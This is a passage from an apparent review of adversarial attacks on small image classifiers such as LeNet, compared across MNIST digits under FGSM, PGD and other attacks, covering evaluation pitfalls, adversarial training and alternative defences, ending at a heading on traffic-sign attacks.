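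After one epoch, the blended scores varied widely. The 20 LeNets that named objects averaged 0.181, with a standard deviation of 0.195. Kunhardt's group attributed the spread to never showing the networks the same blend twice. A flaw in R could also produce it, because a network that gives every image the same label scores 1. If one LeNet still did this and the other 19 scored 0.14, the average would be 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.19.

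Earlier work had shown that robustness can depend on properties of the images unrelated to their meaning. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that a person would label the same way as the originals. Ordinary networks reached similar accuracy on all the variants, but the robustness of adversarially trained networks differed considerably between them.

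### The same comparison under PGD

All of Kunhardt's scores come from FGSM. The group chose it because it fooled the networks in preliminary tests and needed little compute, which mattered because they had 360 networks to attack at several stages of training. They acknowledged that this went against published advice, but argued that they didn't need a strong attack because they weren't claiming to have a defence. That argument is reasonable for the gap between digits and photographs, which is too large for a better attack to close. It is much less convincing for a gap of 0.05 between two architectures, because FGSM may miss more adversarial examples on one than on the other.

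Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, give an idea of how much FGSM can overstate a network's robustness. Over the same range of budgets, they attacked a small digit network with two convolutional layers and 98.63% accuracy on unaltered digits. At ε = 0.15, its accuracy was 60.2% under FGSM but only 32.5% under PGD. The accuracies over the whole range give an R of 0.56 for FGSM and 0.44 for PGD. Changing the attack on this one network changed R more than twice as much as replacing LeNet with ResNet-50 did. The true gap between the attacks may be slightly larger, because PGD's 20 steps of 0.01 are too few for the larger budgets.

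*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new architectures under PGD, using a LeNet-5 with ReLU and max-pooling and a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and many more filters per layer than usual. PGD took 100 steps of ε/10. The images were digits from QMNIST, a reconstruction of MNIST from the original NIST data, and clothing from Fashion-MNIST, whose images are also grey and 28 by 28 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and its last row gives R calculated from all twelve budgets tested, up to 0.216.

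| L∞ budget ε | LeNet-5, digits | WideResNet, digits | LeNet-5, clothing | WideResNet, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.91 | 99.46 | 90.54 | 93.57 |
| 0.016 | 98.00 | 99.03 | 55.67 | 13.54 |
| 0.047 | 93.43 | 96.72 | 8.95 | 0.00 |
| 0.078 | 79.66 | 75.85 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.125 | 35.52 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.157 | 11.61 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| R | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

LeNet-5, the older network, has the higher score here. It also scored higher on a third set, of handwritten Japanese characters, with an R of 0.42 against ResNet-50's 0.33. The scores in this table are not on the same scale as Kunhardt's because they cover a narrower interval. Over 0 to 0.3, the digit scores would be about 0.37 for LeNet-5 and 0.31 for ResNet-50, since both networks misread nearly everything beyond 0.216. LeNet-5's 0.37 under PGD is well below the 0.521 that Kunhardt's LeNets scored under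 FGSM, as expected, since PGD is the stronger attack.

On digits, WideResNet was more accurate up to ε = 0.047 and LeNet-5 from ε = 0.078. If R covered only budgets up to 0.047, WideResNet would score 0.99 and LeNet-5 0.98. Which network is more robust on digits therefore depends on the budget, and a single R over a wide interval does not show this. On clothing, WideResNet had already lost its lead at a budget of one grey level, where it classified 77.6% of the images correctly and LeNet-5 84.0%.

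The evidence is too weak to conclude that PGD reversed Kunhardt's ranking. Yadav and colleagues tested WideResNet-28-10 rather than ResNet-50, and they trained it for 20 epochs but LeNet-5 for 50. Kunhardt's results show that a residual network's score can change considerably with further training. The comparison was also a side check in a study of other models, without 20 copies of each network. Running PGD on Kunhardt's ResNets at epochs 100 and 125 would show whether their late gain was real or whether FGSM had merely become less effective against them.

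Under the stronger attack, changing the images still affected R more than changing the network. Changing from digits to clothing lowered LeNet-5's R by 0.41, while changing from LeNet-5 to WideResNet on digits lowered R by 0.09. The digit and clothing images are the same size and have no colour, so the number of input values cannot explain the drop from digits to clothing either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a different grouping of the image sets, with FGSM lowering accuracy less on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

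Yadav's study focused mainly on kernel machines, classifiers that predate deep learning and score an image by its similarity to each training image. One of them correctly classified 98.23% of the unaltered digits, slightly fewer than LeNet-5. At ε = 0.125 it still classified 61.8% correctly, compared with 35.5% for LeNet-5 and 1.7% for WideResNet. The attacks were designed for neural networks, so these results may overstate how robust kernel machines are, although Yadav's group consider this unlikely. They also tried a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and it reduced the accuracy of both this kernel machine and LeNet-5 less than PGD did.

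Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. How they compare with LeNet on attacked digits seems to be an open question. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) includes MNIST experiments with Auto-PGD that vary the number of training images and the signal-to-noise ratio. The results show when adversarial training works for a transformer, but they don't compare the transformer with a convolutional network.

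## Five networks under four attacks, with conflicting rankings

The comparisons in the previous section each relied mainly on one attack. Zarras and colleagues (2025), in *PeerJ Computer Science*, ran four attacks on a fully connected network, a LeNet, a "simple CNN", VGG11 and MobileNetV2. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiments five times. VGG11, from 2014, has eight convolutional and three dense layers. MobileNetV2, designed for phones in 2018, has many more layers but far fewer parameters.

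For three of the networks, accuracy on MNIST fell by these percentages:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11 | 1 | 6 | 93 |
| VGG11 | 4 | 15 | 2 | 93 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 96 |

Of the three, LeNet did worst under FGSM, best under PGD and came in the middle under Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool defeated all of them.

LeNet classified only about 91% of the digits correctly before any attack, so DeepFool cannot have lowered its accuracy by 93 percentage points. Either the 93% is a percentage of the starting accuracy, which would leave LeNet at about 6%, or one of the two numbers is wrong. LeNet's accuracy under the other three attacks differs by at most one point whether the reported drops are percentage points or percentages of the starting accuracy.

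### Do pooling and simplicity protect LeNet?

Zarras and colleagues attribute LeNet's small losses to its simple structure and its pooling layers. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer welcomed the finding as useful for designing robust models for devices with limited resources, while another called the statistical significance of the evaluation superficial.

The other two networks offer a rough test of the explanation. VGG11 has five max-pooling layers, LeNet has two, and MobileNetV2 has none between its convolutional layers because it shrinks the image by moving some filters two pixels at a time. If pooling protects a network, VGG11 should lose the least and MobileNetV2 the most. The Carlini-Wagner results follow that order (2, 6 and 17). The PGD results contradict it, although PGD is the attack under which LeNet does best.

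Simplicity, measured by the number of parameters, could explain the PGD results, where LeNet lost 1, MobileNetV2 3 and VGG11 15. It doesn't explain the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner results, where VGG11 lost the least despite being the largest of the three. Kunhardt's experiments also count against this explanation, because a network with a single hidden layer was much easier to fool than either LeNet or ResNet-50. Isolating the effect of pooling would require training two LeNets that differ only in whether they pool, and attacking both in the same way.

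### Two attacks that did too little damage

PGD did less damage than FGSM to LeNet and MobileNetV2, which should not happen at equal budgets if PGD is set up well. Zarras and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for FGSM. In Yadav's study, PGD lowered the accuracy of a LeNet-5 by 0.9 points at ε = 0.016 and by 87 points at 0.157. One would therefore expect a loss of about 1% from a PGD budget of about four grey levels out of 255. Zarras's PGD either had a much smaller budget than FGSM or did not use its full budget, for example because its steps were too few or too short. Zarras and colleagues acknowledge the fixed attack settings as a limitation, which is serious here because settings that suit one network can fail on another.

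VGG11 showed the reverse pattern, losing 15% under PGD and only 4% under FGSM. A small effective budget for PGD could explain this too. If VGG11's loss surface is sharply curved, one large step may miss adversarial examples that several small steps would find nearby. If LeNet's loss is closer to linear, the large step works well and the small steps don't get far enough. This is a guess, but it accounts for both rows without assuming that either network is more robust.

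The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should eventually succeed on almost every image, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. The drops in accuracy of only 2%, 6% and 17% mean the search usually ended before it crossed the decision boundary. The ranking in that column may therefore reflect how quickly the search progresses on each network more than how far away the boundary is.

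DeepFool has no fixed budget either, and it did succeed. Its column shows that adversarial examples exist for nearly every digit, but not how large the changes were. If DeepFool needed changes with an average L2 length of 2 on LeNet and 1 on VGG11, LeNet would be more robust by that measure, even though both networks lost 93%.

Zarras's group ran DeepFool with the default values in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, an open-source collection of attacks. The defaults are at most 100 iterations, gradients for the ten highest-scoring classes, and an "epsilon" of 0.000001. This epsilon is DeepFool's overshoot, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had set at 2%, though it is easy to misread as a perturbation budget.

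### A LeNet that misread one digit in eleven

An accuracy of 91% is very low for a LeNet on MNIST, closer to that of LeCun's plain linear classifier than to that of the 1998 LeNet-5. Training probably went wrong or stopped early. The network is too inaccurate to be a sensible choice for reading digits, and the results may not carry over to a properly trained one.

Low starting accuracy can also make a network look more robust than it is. If the user supplies no labels, the FGSM code in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses the network's own predictions as labels. The attack then pushes every image away from the network's original prediction, which may change a wrong prediction to the correct digit.

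Suppose a network classifies 9,100 of 10,000 digits correctly. An attack fools it on 500 of those and accidentally corrects 400 of the 900 it had misread. Accuracy falls only from 91% to 90%, although the attack fooled the network on 5.5% of the digits it had read correctly. A network with 99% accuracy has only 100 misread digits that an attack could correct. It is unclear whether Zarras's group supplied the true labels to FGSM and PGD, so accidental corrections may have affected those results. DeepFool always moves away from the network's first answer, so accidental corrections could account for much of the 6% that LeNet may have kept. Counting only the digits that a network read correctly before the attack removes the problem.

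### A study that found LeNet more fragile

Ren (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about LeNet in *Comparison of Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Handwritten Digit Recognition*. Ren attacked a LeNet and a deeper "SimpleCNN" on MNIST with FGSM at six budgets. The table shows the percentage of digits each network classified correctly.

| ε | LeNet | SimpleCNN |
|---|---|---|
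| 0 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| 0.05 | 76.1 | 94.2 |
| 0.10 | 34.1 | 80.1 |
| 0.15 | 14.8 | 58.7 |
| 0.20 | 9.8 | 36.7 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| 0.30 | 6.1 | 14.5 |

SimpleCNN did better than LeNet at every budget, and its slightly higher starting accuracy is far too small to explain the gap. Kunhardt's robustness score R is 0.33 for LeNet and 0.59 for SimpleCNN.

Ren attributes SimpleCNN's advantage over LeNet to its depth, ReLU units, max-pooling, larger filters and padding, and possibly a better match with the Adam optimiser used in training. All of these changed at once, so it is unclear from the experiment which of them mattered. Zarras's group, by contrast, cite pooling as a reason LeNet beat other networks. Ren does not report the filter counts or activation functions of the LeNet tested, so it is also unclear whether that network had ReLU units and max-pooling too.

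The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Zarras's FGSM results, LeNet also did worst of the three networks in the first table. The results differ more in how much accuracy LeNet lost. At a nominal ε of 0.2, Zarras's LeNet kept about 80% accuracy and Ren's kept 9.8%.

Kunhardt's LeNets fall between the two under the same attack. If accuracy never rises as the budget grows, a LeNet that starts at 91% and still has 80% at ε = 0.2 must have an R of at least 0.59 over the interval from 0 to 0.3, even if it misreads everything beyond 0.2. The networks called LeNet in the three studies therefore have R values of 0.33, 0.52 and at least 0.59. That spread is at least five times the gap Kunhardt found between LeNet and ResNet-50.

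Different pixel scales could produce a gap of this size. Programmers often rescale MNIST so that its pixel values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A budget of 0.2 on that scale is about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. Ren's LeNet kept 76% at 0.05, which is close to what Zarras's kept at 0.2. Differences in the networks and their training could contribute too.

Ren also suggests that newer models are becoming less prone to attack, but two small, older networks cannot support that claim. Ren does acknowledge the limits of testing two models with one attack on one image set.

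### Checks for a sound comparison

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues drew up a checklist of mistakes that had led researchers to overestimate robustness. They planned to keep revising it, and the current version dates from February 2019. They wrote it for papers that propose defences, but most of the checks apply equally to undefended networks. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a bad evaluation can pass every item.

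A comparison of attacks first needs to state the norm, the budget, the attacker's goal and all the attack settings. During peer review, a third reviewer of Zarras's paper noted that the manuscript lacked the attack settings, and PeerJ accepted the paper after one more revision. Ranking the networks would also require the same ε on the same pixel scale in the FGSM and PGD columns.

For any network, Carlini and colleagues advise looking for a fault in the attack if a multi-step attack does less damage than a single-step one, or if an attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeds less than 100% of the time. Both occur in LeNet's row.

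Doubling the number of steps is a simple way to check whether PGD ran long enough. If LeNet's loss rises from 1% to 20%, the first run was too short to give a meaningful figure. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8 grey levels, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level each. Starting from several random points also helps, and the checklist cites earlier work that found ten effective.

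Accuracy should be measured at many budgets, up to the point where the network fails completely. If a network still beats random guessing at an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attack is faulty. Ren's study meets much of this requirement, and the curve shows the same ranking at every budget tested. But Ren used only FGSM, which the checklist rules out as a sole attack. Goodfellow and his co-authors write in the checklist that FGSM was never meant to be a strong test of robustness.

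For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the checklist calls for the mean or median size of the change and includes a sanity check. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a larger median for any network would mean the attack had failed.

The checklist also warns against concluding that "A is more robust under one attack and B under another". A digit counts as safe only if it survives every attack within the budget, so the results must be combined digit by digit. Zarras's averages allow only a rough estimate. If FGSM and PGD had the same budget, at least one of them fooled between 11% (if PGD fooled no digit that FGSM had not) and 12% (if they fooled entirely different digits) of the digits LeNet had classified correctly. The same calculation gives 15% to 19% for VGG11 and 8% to 11% for MobileNetV2. LeNet ranked first under PGD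 alone, but MobileNetV2 does at least as well when the two attacks are combined. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool usually measure changes by L2, so their results should not be included in this calculation.

A varied set of attacks guards against misleading gradients. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that most earlier work tested defences with only a few attacks, usually FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, the same four that Zarras's group chose. All four follow gradients, so gradient masking can affect any of them. Researchers can also test with an attack that uses only the network's outputs, or with images altered to fool a different network. Both should do less damage than PGD. PGD caused only a 1% loss on Zarras's LeNet, so a larger loss from either test would mean that PGD had understated the network's vulnerability.

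Much of this would have taken little extra programming. The library that Zarras's group used includes AutoAttack, which by default combines PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and the gradient-free Square attack, and applies them all with one stated norm and budget. AttackBench, which compares gradient-based attacks, limits how often each attack may query the network, so that none looks stronger merely because it ran longer.

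*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a later paper, argues that a standard set of attacks is not enough. It studied each defence for likely weak points and built an attack to exploit them. Zarras's networks had no defences, but the same approach would mean tuning the step size and loss separately for LeNet, VGG11 and MobileNetV2 instead of using the same settings for all three.

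Comparing architectures also requires care in training, which the checklist barely covers. The networks should reach similar accuracy on unaltered digits, and several copies of each should be trained from different random weights. Zarras's five runs reflect the variation from these starting weights only if the group retrained the networks each time. Input size also matters, because the standard VGG11 halves the image five times and a 28-pixel digit shrinks to a single pixel after four. The group must therefore have enlarged the digits or altered the network.

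## Training small digit networks on attacked images

The networks compared in the last two sections had no defence. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images generated afresh during training. Goodfellow's group tried this with FGSM in 2014, and their maxout network still misread 17.9% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.25. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD instead and reported much better results at a larger ε.

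### An inner search and an outer update

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximization is an attack, a search for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered digits. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered digits and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

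This procedure treats the altered digits as fixed while it updates the weights, even though the worst change to each digit depends on those weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, since ReLUs and max-pooling make the loss non-smooth at some points and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other attacks that use only gradients.

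FGSM is too weak for the inner search when the budget is large. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 8 grey levels, a residual network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 90.9% of photographs attacked with FGSM but none of those attacked with PGD. It did better on the FGSM photographs than on unaltered ones (87.4%). This can happen because FGSM uses the true label to compute a very restricted kind of change, and a network can learn to recognise the label from that change.

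### A digit network that withstood ε = 0.3

Mądry's MNIST network has the outline of a LeNet but is larger. Its two convolutional layers have 32 and 64 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and its hidden layer has 1,024 units. That hidden layer alone has at least a million weights, compared with 61,706 parameters in a whole modernised LeNet-5. After ordinary training the network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training at the same budget gave these results:

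| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from 20 starting points | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 starting points | 89.3% |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

Training on attacked images lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 0.4 percentage points. For comparison, the undefended LeNet-5 in Yadav's study was only 11.6% accurate under PGD at about half this perturbation budget.

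Longer attacks still lowered the accuracy by almost four points, to 89.3%. Each PGD step moved a pixel by 0.01, so 40 steps cannot move it across a permitted range up to 0.6 wide. The 89.3% is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack. Mądry's group published the code and invited others to attack the network. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best attack a year later had lowered the accuracy only to 88.79%.

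The same method worked much less well on photographs. A wide residual network trained on images attacked with changes of up to 8 grey levels (0.031) per pixel correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 45.8% of those attacked with PGD.

### What happened to the smallest networks

Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of the digit network. The smallest had 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units. They kept doubling all three numbers, and the fourth doubling gave the main network.

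Small networks trained on digits attacked with PGD at ε = 0.3 ended up giving every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to read digits accurately with ordinary training. The loss function helps explain this collapse. A network that ignores the image and gives each digit a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), which no attack can raise. Suppose a small network could classify 70% of attacked digits correctly with a loss of 0.1 each, but misread the other 30% with a loss of 10 each. Its average loss would be 3.07, so training would favour the constant answer.

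As network capacity grew, the loss on digits attacked with PGD fell. Larger networks were also somewhat more robust to FGSM after ordinary training, and attacks transferred less well between them.

The LeNet-5 of 1998, with 6 and 16 filters, falls between the second and third sizes in this series. The common version, with 20 and 50 filters and 500 hidden units, is close to the fourth. A network of the original size might therefore fail to train at ε = 0.3, while the common version probably has enough capacity. A smaller budget makes the task easier. At ε = 0.1, the small PGD-trained network that Tjeng's group checked had a worst-case error of at most 7.21%. So the experiment with network size shows that the largest budget a network can learn to withstand depends on its capacity, not that small LeNets can't benefit from adversarial training.

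### Attacks measured in other norms

Mądry's network was trained only against L∞ changes, and other researchers soon attacked it with other kinds. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* appeared four months later (L1 is the sum of all the pixel changes). In the broadest objection, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on six classifiers and kept the smallest successful change for each digit.

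In the table, the first number in each cell is the median size of that change. The second is the accuracy when the change is limited to an L2 length of 1.5, an L∞ length of 0.3, or 12 pixels. The thresholded network turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the digit. The last two rows are Schott's own models.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
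| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Thresholded convolutional network | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS with thresholding | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

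Mądry's network was easier to fool than the ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the digits. It was somewhat harder to fool than the ordinary one when changes were measured by L2 distance, so the claim in Schott's paper that the L2 changes needed are "as small as for undefended networks" is slightly overstated.

Mądry's group had reported much better L2 results, with good accuracy even against changes of length 4.5. The difference comes from the attacks used. DeepFool, which follows gradients, gave a median L2 distance of 9.0 on this network, which is large enough to fail the sanity check in Carlini and colleagues' checklist. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, found changes with a median length of 1.4.

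Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was at least 90% confident that the image showed a 1. They succeeded with both the ordinary network and Mądry's, and the images looked nothing like a 1. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 constrains the network's behavior close to real digits but doesn't limit its confidence far from them.

"Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST" also argues that Mądry's network does little better than thresholding the input pixels. The median L∞ distance to an adversarial image is 0.34 for both networks. But under attacks limited to ε = 0.3, the thresholded network misread 36% of the digits and Mądry's misread 12%. The accuracy of Mądry's network stays high up to the perturbation size used in training and then drops sharply, so the comparison depends heavily on the size chosen. Thresholding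 seems to account for much of the improvement over an ordinary network, but not all of it.

### Why thresholding works on digits

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so setting every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1 removes most of the changes an attacker can make with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.3. The attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 or lower an inked one to 0.7, and thresholding undoes both. Only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip, and most of those are the grey edges of strokes. The protection disappears at ε = 0.5. It also works poorly on photographs, which have many values near any threshold and lose most of their content in black and white.

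Thresholding does not stop an attacker who can change a few pixels completely, and it can even help an L2 attacker. Turning a blank pixel into a fully inked one normally takes a change of 1. With a threshold at 0.5, a change of 0.5 is enough, and an edge pixel at 0.45 needs a change of only 0.05. This probably explains why the thresholded network had a smaller L2 distance than the ordinary one (0.9 against 1.1).

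Mądry and colleagues had found something similar inside their own network. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, adversarial training left only three in use, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter no longer compares neighbouring pixels. It computes

max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel x, with constants α and β. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, any pixel below 0.1 gives 0 whatever an attacker with a budget of 0.3 does to it. Inked pixels get no such protection, since lowering one from 1 to 0.7 still halves the filter's response from 0.6 to 0.3. But blank pixels make up most of a digit image.

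These filters can also explain why DeepFool failed on the network. A pixel below all three thresholds passes back no gradient, so a gradient-based attack cannot detect that raising it much further would change the classification. The second layer's weights also covered a wider range than in an ordinary network, so a pixel that crosses the thresholds may have an unusually large effect, which would fit the median of four pixels.

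The two groups got different results with thresholds added by hand. Mądry's group built the features they had observed into a network that had no adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test digit. Schott's thresholded network kept 64% accuracy. One likely reason is that Schott's version outputs only 0 or 1, which removes small changes to both ink and blank pixels, while Mądry's filters let changes to ink through. The 64% is also only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack.

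Mądry's network used only three of its first-layer filters after training, and LeNet-5 has six, which complicates the argument about size. The extra filters in Mądry's network may have helped mainly by giving training more chances to find good thresholds. If so, starting a LeNet-5 with suitable filters might let it train at ε = 0.3 without making it larger.

### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

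Schott's alternative is called analysis by synthesis, or ABS. It has ten separate generative networks (variational autoencoders), one for each digit. The network for 7s learns to draw 7s from a short list of settings z, which might control features such as slant or thickness. To classify an image x, the program looks for the settings with which each network c can best reproduce it:

score_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ]

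G_c(z) is the drawing, σ sets how much a mismatch counts, and the penalty is larger for unusual settings. For each digit class, the program tries 8,000 random settings and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. After a weighting step, it picks the digit with the best score.

This design limits how easily a small change can alter the answer. Suppose an image of a 7 is at an L2 distance of 3 from the best drawing of a 7 and 5 from the best drawing of a 1. A change of length 0.5 can at worst make these distances 3.5 and 4.5, so the program still answers 7. Ignoring the penalty, an attacker needs a change of at least (5 − 3)/2 = 1 to alter the answer. With the penalty included, Schott's group calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 for ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method based on adversarial training. The guarantee assumes that the program finds the best drawing, an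 assumption the group checked only by extensive sampling.

ABS also adds a small constant to every class's score before converting the scores to probabilities. If an image matches none of the ten networks' drawings, the constant dominates and every digit gets about 10%. The distance-based output of the 1998 LeNet-5 served a similar purpose, but it compared computed features rather than pixels.

Plain ABS has the best L2 result but only 8% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The thresholded version does well in L∞ and L0 but loses most of that L2 advantage. Schott and colleagues argue that the smallest changes that fool ABS make a digit look partly like another one, so the mistake makes sense to a person. They support this with sample images rather than a test of human readers.

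All the ABS figures in the table come from its designers. Attackers cannot compute the gradients of ABS directly, which could make it look stronger than it is. Schott's group tried to compensate with attacks that estimate the gradients, attacks that use only the model's answers, and an attack that moves the image step by step toward the best drawing of a wrong digit. They acknowledged that better attacks might exist.

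Adversarial training has had more influence than ABS. Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, still called it the most effective defence, and Malekzadeh Goradel's group used it in their 2026 experiments on image size. ABS needs a separate generative network for every class and a long search for every image, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The three studies below all compare their methods with training on PGD images, not with ABS.

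### Training LeNet itself

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier similar to LeNet-5 on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Its convolutional layers have 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and it has no hidden dense layer. This gives it about 62,000 to 83,000 parameters, depending on how it treats the image borders, which is close to the number in a modernised LeNet-5.

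Wang and Yu's own method replaces PGD in the inner search with a second network, the generator, which takes a digit and outputs a change to it. The two networks train together, the generator to produce changes that raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to recognize both unaltered and altered digits. The generator does not use the classifier's weights when it alters a digit, so they expected the method to help mainly against black-box attacks. The last column of the table gives accuracy on digits altered with PGD to fool a separate classifier, trained in the same way from different starting weights.

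| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.40% | 23.70% | 0.00% | 3.41% |
| On PGD images | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% | 95.01% |
| Against a generator | 99.32% | 94.66% | 87.09% | 95.78% |

The second row is the best evidence here that a network with about as many parameters as LeNet-5 can learn to resist large L∞ changes. The first table in this section suggests that a longer attack with more starting points would lower the 92.92% accuracy by a few points. The network also has four to five times as many filters per layer as LeNet-5, so the result doesn't show whether LeNet-5's six and 16 filters are enough.

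Wang and Yu also tested a classifier trained on attacked digits generated against a fixed, undefended network. It correctly classified at least 88% of digits from transferred attacks but none from a white-box PGD attack. High accuracy on transferred attacks is therefore not enough to show that a network is robust.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) changed the labels instead of the images. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the right digit to 1. Label smoothing lowers it to 1 − α and divides the remaining α among wrong digits. In the "Boltzmann" version, most of the α goes to the digits with the lowest current scores. A LeNet trained this way with α = 0.005 classified 83.8% of MNIST digits correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.2.

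That figure is hard to compare with other studies, because Ren's and Zarras's undefended LeNets gave such different results at the same nominal budget. In Goibert and Dohmatob's own experiments, smoothing improved on ordinary training. Training on PGD images worked even better against FGSM, BIM and DeepFool on LeNet, even though they used only three PGD steps. One variant of smoothing beat PGD training against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Training on PGD images also took at least three times as long as training with smoothing.

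Goibert and Dohmatob argue that smoothing works partly by shrinking the gradients of the logits. Smaller gradients alone don't make a network more robust. If the right digit leads by 8 points and the attacker can reduce that lead by 40 points per unit of ε, the attack needs an ε of about 0.2. If smoothing halves both numbers, the attack still needs 0.2. Rescaled logits can nevertheless make attacks fail without moving the boundary, as had already happened with defensive distillation. Smoothing may also move the boundary away from the data, as Goibert and Dohmatob suggest, but they tested it only with attacks that follow gradients, so their results can't settle whether it does.

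Amerehi and Healy compared LeNet with ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, a Wide ResNet and a Swin Transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs rather than digits. They distorted training images with noise or changes to colour and brightness, and added the name of the distortion to the label. A noisy picture of a horse might be labelled 0.93 horse and 0.07 noise. At test time they ignored the outputs for the distortions.

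With three kinds of distortion, the CIFAR-10 error on unaltered photographs fell by an average of 23% across the five networks. LeNet's error fell by less, from 15.0% to about 12.9%, while Swin's fell from 14.2% to 8.1%. At ε = 0.3, Amerehi and Healy report average reductions of 53% in the FGSM error and 24% in the error under 40-step PGD. These relative reductions are averages over all five networks, so they don't show how much LeNet gained under attack.

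The accuracies under attack also look too high. An ε of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, nearly ten times the limit Mądry's group used on the same photographs. Under PGD with an ε of 0.3, Amerehi and Healy's Wide ResNet kept 32% accuracy when trained with the new labels and 5% when trained ordinarily. Mądry's ordinarily trained wide network kept only 3.5% at 8 grey levels. Either the PGD attack was too weak or the two studies used different pixel scales.

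Their adversarial training raises the same doubt. Training on PGD images at ε = 0.3 reportedly increased LeNet's error on unaltered photographs from 15.0% to 26.6% and ResNet-50's from 10.1% to 21.8%, a loss of about 12 percentage points of accuracy for each network. But photographs altered by 77 grey levels should be extremely hard to learn from, so the training attack was probably much weaker than stated.

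## Attacks on early traffic-sign networks

The attacks on digits in the earlier sections altered image files. The same attacks work on images of traffic signs, but an attacker trying to mislead a car can rarely access the image file. They usually have to alter the sign itself, which a moving camera photographs from changing distances and angles.

### Digital noise on American signs

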